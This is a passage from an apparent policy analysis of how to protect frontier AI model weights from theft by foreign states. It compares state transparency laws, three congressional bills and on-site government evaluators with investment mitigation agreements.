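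Cost is the main difficulty. A developer that spends heavily on security, and slows its researchers down with locked rooms and approval forms, may lose to a competitor that doesn't. The Institute for Progress (2025), a think tank, therefore wants the government to make it commercially sensible to protect against hostile states, for example by offering sites and energy for secure data centers. A binding rule for all the leading developers would also solve this problem, because none of them could gain by spending less. Small laboratories, where an investor's observer can learn the most, might need help to comply.

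California, New York and Illinois have begun with transparency, passing laws on safety frameworks and incident reporting for frontier AI, according to the American Enterprise Institute's *Regulating the Frontier* (2026). Publishing a security policy lets outsiders criticize it, but the policy may still fail to stop a foreign intelligence service.

Three bills in Congress go further, though they mainly address whether a model is safe to release rather than whether someone can steal it. *The strongest AI bills yet* (Hashim, Irwin and Ford, 2026) compares them. The MONITOR Act would require approval before a developer releases an advanced model. The revised FRONTIER Act sets no binding federal safety standards. The original relied on audits, incident reports and risk-management plans, according to Ripon Advance's *Obernolte, Franklin offer bipartisan bill to set national rules for advanced AI*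 (July 2026). The SAFE AI Act, still a discussion draft, would place government evaluators inside AI companies and require models to meet government standards.

Evaluators who work on site every day would notice far more than officials who visit once in several years. If the standards covered the storage of weights, the evaluators could check the access list and logs at every large developer, whether or not it has a foreign investor. They would also add to the number of people with access to sensitive systems, so they would need to be vetted as carefully as the engineers. Most of the SAFE AI Act's measures would take effect only 18 months after it became law, whereas a mitigation agreement can bind a developer from the day its deal closes.
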